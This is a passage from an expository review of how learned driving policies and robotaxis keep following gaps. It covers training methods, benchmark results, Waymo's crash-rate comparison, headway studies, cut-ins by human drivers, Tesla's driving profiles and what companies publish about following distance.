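Careful driving by one car was apparently not enough to prevent collisions during training either. When one car had a collision weight below 0.1, as in 49% of the collisions, the other car's weight made little difference to how often the two collided. Sisask and colleagues suggest that avoiding a collision takes both drivers. But the figures do not separate collisions by which car hit the other, which matters for following distance because a careful driver can leave more room behind a reckless one but can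 do little about a reckless driver behind.

### Varied rewards as a remedy

A common reply is that the training partners were too similar. If reward weights vary from car to car, a gap that is safe only behind cautious drivers will sometimes lead to a crash, so the policy should learn to leave more room.

The best evidence for this remedy comes from Gigaflow. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested its policy on three benchmarks without further training, among rule-based cars it had never encountered. In Waymax, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, or about 0.4%. The researchers reviewed all 187 collisions and judged five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. On nuPlan, they attributed all 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios to faulty starting positions, sensor noise or other road users.

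These results are very good, but Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged their own policy's collisions, and the other vehicles mostly followed variants of the IDM. Distelzweig and colleagues object that IDM cars are predictable and cooperative, so doing well among them does not show that a policy can cope with every kind of driver. Gigaflow's best-known safety figure, 17.5 years of driving between incidents, does not show how the policy performs among unfamiliar drivers either, because it comes from traffic made up entirely of copies of the policy, all with reward weights set to prioritise safety.

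It is also unclear how much of Gigaflow's success is due to varied rewards. The Tartu policies trained with varied rewards too, but collided about five times as often as Gigaflow's in Waymax. Gigaflow had far more training, a network ten times larger and some cars that braked at random.

For BehaviorBench, Distelzweig and colleagues also trained a policy with varied rewards for 10¹¹ steps, about a tenth as many as Gigaflow's largest run. With its "normal" settings, this policy caused collisions in 3.7% of the interactive scenarios with IDM cars, hardly better than the plain policy's 4.0%. The two policies also had different controls, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of varied rewards. But it suggests that varied rewards are not sufficient at this scale. Distelzweig and colleagues consider Gigaflow's approach highly effective but note that it needs a great deal of training and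 that someone has to choose the range of rewards.

Varying rewards during training also lets an operator change a policy's caution without retraining it. The BehaviorBench policy takes as input a minimum time to collision with the car ahead. During training, this limit varied between 0 and 10 seconds, and a car lost 0.1 points for every step it spent below the limit. Lowering the limit from 3 seconds to zero in testing raised the at-fault collision rate from 3.7% to 4.8% and the average speed by 0.7 m/s.

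Distelzweig and colleagues also show a dense motorway scene in which cars with "aggressive" settings, including a limit of 1 second, tailgate each other, while cars with "cautious" settings, including a limit of 8 seconds, leave noticeably more room. The two groups also have different speed limits and collision penalties. Distelzweig and colleagues do not give measured gaps.

### Training behind cars that brake hard

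A car's reward weights don't determine how hard it can brake. *SHRED* trains cars, cyclists and pedestrians together, each with its own rewards. It also varies the cars' size, acceleration and steering, but gives them all the same braking limit of 5 m/s². On 80 difficult scenarios from the InterPlan benchmark, the resulting policy scored 67.5, compared with 54.2 for one trained with scripted pedestrians and no cyclists.

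At 15 m/s, with a half-second delay and braking of 5 m/s² for both cars, the following car needs a gap of 7.5 metres. If the lead car brakes at 8 m/s² instead, the following car needs 15.9 metres. A car would not learn to leave the longer gap from *SHRED*'s training.

*DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from Xiaomi's electric-car division, describes adding harder braking to training because recordings rarely contain it. At the start of each scenario, every vehicle roughly in line ahead of the learning car has a 3% chance of being selected. Each selected vehicle then has a 5% chance every 0.2 seconds of braking to a stop at up to 10 m/s², so on average it starts braking after about four seconds.

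Training among cars that brake suddenly seems a more direct way to teach a safe gap than varying rewards, but the benchmark results do not show whether it worked. In one comparison, self-play policies trained with sudden braking and two other disturbances averaged 92.3 points on nuPlan, while those trained without any of the three averaged 93.1. The cars in nuPlan either follow the IDM or repeat recorded trajectories, so they rarely brake as hard as the cars added in training. A policy that leaves more room for such braking could lose points for slower progress without gaining any for safety.

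Collision rates and benchmark scores cannot show whether a policy keeps a longer gap, reacts faster or avoids the situation altogether. When Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested Gigaflow's policy behind a scripted car that stopped unexpectedly, the policy overtook the stopped car. This reaction was sensible, but the policy might have needed more room if the next lane had been occupied.

A direct test would put the policy behind a scripted lead car in a single lane with no room to overtake, at 10, 15 and 20 m/s. Once the gap had settled, the lead car would brake at 2, 4, 6 or 8 m/s², and researchers would record the gap before braking and any impact speed. Repeating the test with policies trained among copies of themselves, among cars with varied rewards and among cars that brake hard would show which kind of training lengthens the gap.

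## Following gaps and rear-end crashes of automated cars on public roads

Waymo's driverless cars rarely run into the vehicle ahead. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found two such crashes in about 50 million miles on city streets between 2021 and 2024, counting only those serious enough for a person to report to the police. Human drivers would have had about 22 over the same distance. Teoh and colleagues work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by insurers.

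### How the institute compared crash rates

Companies must report crashes of automated cars to the federal road-safety agency, NHTSA. Until June 2025 they had to report almost any physical contact, whereas human drivers often don't report minor crashes to anyone. Comparing reported crashes directly would therefore make automated cars look worse than they are.

To correct for this, Teoh and colleagues read the account of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. After they removed duplicates, incidents off public roads and incidents involving cars under manual control, 736 remained. They judged 159 of these (22%) to be definitely or possibly reportable, and 64 of the 159 involved driverless Waymo cars.

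Waymo's crash rates are its crashes divided by the mileage the company publishes. The rates for human drivers use police records and federal mileage estimates from the same urban areas and years. The comparison leaves out motorways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet operate. The two rear-end rows in the table cover only crashes between two vehicles.

| Crash type | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
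|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower | 60% to 75% lower |
| Hit the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% lower | 63% to 98% lower |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 40% lower | 65% lower to 3% higher |

One more crash into a vehicle ahead would have changed the 91% to 86%, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the difference is clearly large. The evidence that other drivers hit Waymo's cars less often is weaker, because the interval includes the possibility of no difference.

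Human crash rates vary between cities, from 2.40 per million miles in San Francisco to 4.63 in Phoenix. If we weight the human rates by where Waymo drove, Waymo's overall rate is still 67% lower, so the mix of cities explains almost none of the difference. The mix of streets within each city might explain more, because Waymo served only part of each urban area, and the San Francisco comparison includes Oakland and other places where its driverless cars did not go.

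### Why the crash rate does not reveal the gap

Two cars are travelling at the same speed, 1.5 seconds apart. If the lead car makes an emergency stop, a driver behind who looks at a phone for two seconds will hit it. An automated car with the same gap will avoid the crash if it responds in half a second and brakes as hard as the lead car.

The human rate includes crashes by drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so faster and more reliable reactions could account for much of the 91%. Lower speeds or quieter streets could also contribute. Teoh and colleagues had no measurements of following gaps, so they could not separate these causes.

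A longer gap can also help protect a car from being hit from behind, because it allows gentler braking. If the vehicle ahead stops from 15 m/s at 6 m/s², a car following 15 metres behind it with a half-second delay has to brake at 4.3 m/s². A car following at 30 metres only has to brake at 2.7 m/s², which gives the driver behind it more time. But in 28 of Waymo's 64 crashes, the Waymo car was already stopped.

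An automated car can also cause a rear-end crash without striking another vehicle. Among 53 reportable or possibly reportable front-to-rear crashes across all companies, including cars with a safety driver, Teoh and colleagues judged the automated car the main or possible main contributor in seven, but it was the striking vehicle in only three. In at least four crashes, then, it may have been the main contributor without striking the other vehicle. Abrupt braking is one possible reason.

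The crash rate is even weaker evidence about whether Waymo's cars learned their following gap. A programmed time gap, a safety filter and a gap learned from human driving could each produce two crashes in 50 million miles. The software also changed during those four years, and about 80% of the miles were driven in 2024.

### Gaps behind human drivers

Direct measurements of automated cars are less common, and many are of headway rather than the time gap. Headway also includes the time the following car takes to travel the lead car's length. A 5-metre lead car adds a third of a second at 15 m/s and one second at 5 m/s.

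On motorways, the gaps automated cars keep look much like those of human drivers. Beigi, Li and colleagues, in *A Data-Driven Comparison of Car-Following Behaviors of Autonomous and Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026), fitted the Intelligent Driver Model to recordings from around Chicago and Washington, with 59 vehicles of each type. The fitted time gap was 1.53 seconds for automated cars, 1.46 for small human-driven vehicles and 1.87 for large ones. Adding the fitted standstill distances gives a desired gap at 25 m/s of 42 metres for an automated car and 40 for a small human-driven vehicle. These gaps are estimates from a fitted model, and the difference between automated cars and small human-driven vehicles may well be noise. Beigi and colleagues do not identify the automated systems.

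Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, used video from a helicopter that followed driverless robotaxis through Phoenix in January 2023. When a robotaxi followed a human-driven car away from a green light, the headway was about 2 seconds. An older study of human drivers at American intersections found averages of 1.9 to 2.3 seconds, depending on the position in the queue. The robotaxi figure comes from only seven cases and describes pulling away from a light rather than steady following.

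All 169 comparable headways in Waymo's open data were longer than those in Phoenix. Zhang and colleagues point out that the open recordings mostly show software from before 2021 and that Waymo smoothed the trajectories. They conclude that the dataset contains too few short headways and abrupt decelerations. Studies that use it may therefore make Waymo's cars look more cautious than they were by 2023.

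In the Phoenix recordings, the error in the distance between two moving vehicles has a standard deviation of about 1.5 metres. That is accurate enough to tell a one-second gap from a two-second gap at city speeds, but not to check whether a car kept a speed-matching distance of 2.1 metres.

Leungbootnak, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Headway in Heterogeneous and Mixed Traffic Flow*, fitted a curve to headways from five datasets. The most frequent headway was 2.3 seconds in both 1,440 car-following events from Waymo's data and an American dataset with only human drivers. In data from Lyft's automated cars, it was 4.6 seconds. The study did not separate automated followers from human ones, so the matching figures do not show that Waymo's cars follow other cars the way people do.

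An automated car can also be far more cautious than any of these. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), an outside evaluation of the open-source driving system Autoware, reports 120 test runs behind a lead vehicle without a collision. The median for the shortest headway while cruising was 8.51 seconds, while the evaluators considered headways of up to 2.2 seconds normal. A lane full of cars keeping that 8.51-second headway would carry little more than 400 cars an hour. The tests did not take place in public traffic, but they show that outsiders can measure and publish a system's following behaviour.

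### How human drivers behave around automated cars

Several studies have found that people follow automated cars more closely than human-driven ones. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) reports that Wen and colleagues found shorter headways behind automated cars in Waymo's open data, along with more variable driving. A common explanation is that drivers trust the automated car or take advantage of its caution.

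Jiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond behavioural change*, used Lyft's data to test other explanations for the shorter headways behind automated cars. They found that differences in the driving conditions recorded, the automated cars' steadier driving and their different driving characteristics all contributed. Some drivers may still have changed their behaviour, but a person can end up closer to a steady lead car without deciding to take a bigger risk.

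Alhuraish and colleagues studied cut-ins on motorways and main roads. Human drivers left a median gap of 7.58 metres when they moved in front of a Waymo car (706 cut-ins) and 9.57 metres when they moved in front of another human driver (3,172 cut-ins). The cut-ins ahead of Waymo cars also happened at higher speeds, with a median of 51.7 km/h compared with 37.7 km/h. Dividing the median gaps by the median speeds gives time gaps of very roughly 0.5 seconds in front of Waymo cars and 0.9 seconds in front of human drivers. Among cut-ins at similar speeds, the gaps were 7.51 metres for Waymo cars and 9.25 metres for human drivers.

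Most of these cut-ins were less dangerous than the distances suggest. In 91.4% of those ahead of a Waymo car, the other car was at least as fast, so the gap was not closing. A faster car in front pulls away, and the danger is that it may then brake. Alhuraish and colleagues instead interpret the speed difference as a higher closing speed. Gaps below 5 metres were also rarer ahead of Waymo cars, at 9.1% compared with 14.4%.

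The recordings contain 4.5 times as many cut-ins ahead of human drivers as ahead of Waymo cars, but each recording has one Waymo car and often many human-driven ones. The counts therefore do not show whether a longer following gap attracts more cut-ins. A fair comparison would divide the cut-ins ahead of each kind of car by the time that kind spent with a vehicle in the next lane.

By contrast, in the driving-simulator study *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), a higher share of automated trucks reduced the portion of following time that human drivers spent at short gaps from 28.5% to 18.1%. Stable differences between drivers were larger than any effect of the experiment, and the researchers call for field data before assuming the same effect in real traffic.

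### Driving profiles that users choose

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver-assistance system that relies on neural networks, lets the driver choose how assertively the car drives. Tesla's owner's manual, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, lists five profiles. Sloth, the default, stays under the speed limit. Chill tends to use slower lanes and makes few lane changes, while Standard matches the flow of traffic. Hurry drives faster and changes lanes more often, and Mad Max drives faster still and changes lanes even more often.

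None of the five descriptions mentions following distance, although earlier versions did. InsideEVs, a car news site, quoted Tesla as saying an earlier Chill profile would keep "a larger follow distance". Gizmodo reported in early 2022 that Assertive, the most aggressive of the three profiles at the time, would keep a smaller one. Neither description gave a distance in metres or seconds.

A profile that changes only the preferred speed could still change the gap. In the Intelligent Driver Model with the textbook's typical values, a car stuck behind another at 15 m/s settles 27 metres back if its preferred speed is 17 m/s, but only 21 metres back if its preferred speed is 20 m/s, even with the same time-gap setting. Tesla's software may not behave like this model, so one would have to measure the gap under each profile. A simple test would be to compare the profiles behind the same lead car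 at several speeds.

### What companies publish

Waymo publishes its driverless mileage by city and year, so the institute could calculate Waymo's crash rates. Other companies release little or no mileage data, and no national rule requires them to. Their crash reports are public, but nearly all the written accounts are at least partly blacked out, some completely.

Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage by month and location, and whether a person was supervising the car. They also want clearer descriptions of damage and of who or what was in control just before impact. These changes would make crash rates easier to calculate but would not show how closely a car follows.

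Outsiders can measure gaps from Waymo's open recordings, within the limits that Zhang and colleagues describe. The clips last at most 20 seconds, so they cannot show how often a car follows too closely over a whole day. Neither the mileage figures nor the crash reports include the share of time a car follows at less than a stated safe distance.

Such a figure would be especially useful after a software update. In the study, Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead about once every 25 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a new version has fewer of these crashes than human drivers, its cars would need to drive about 7 million miles without one. If the update shortened the following gap from two seconds to one, a day of recordings from the fleet would show it.

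Researchers already calculate similar figures for ordinary cars. *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* reports that time to collision fell below one second in 0.0032% of recorded moments for electric cars and 0.0228% for combustion cars. Robotaxi companies could publish the share of moments in which their cars follow closer than a given time gap or the minimum distance under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, since their cars continuously track the vehicles around them.
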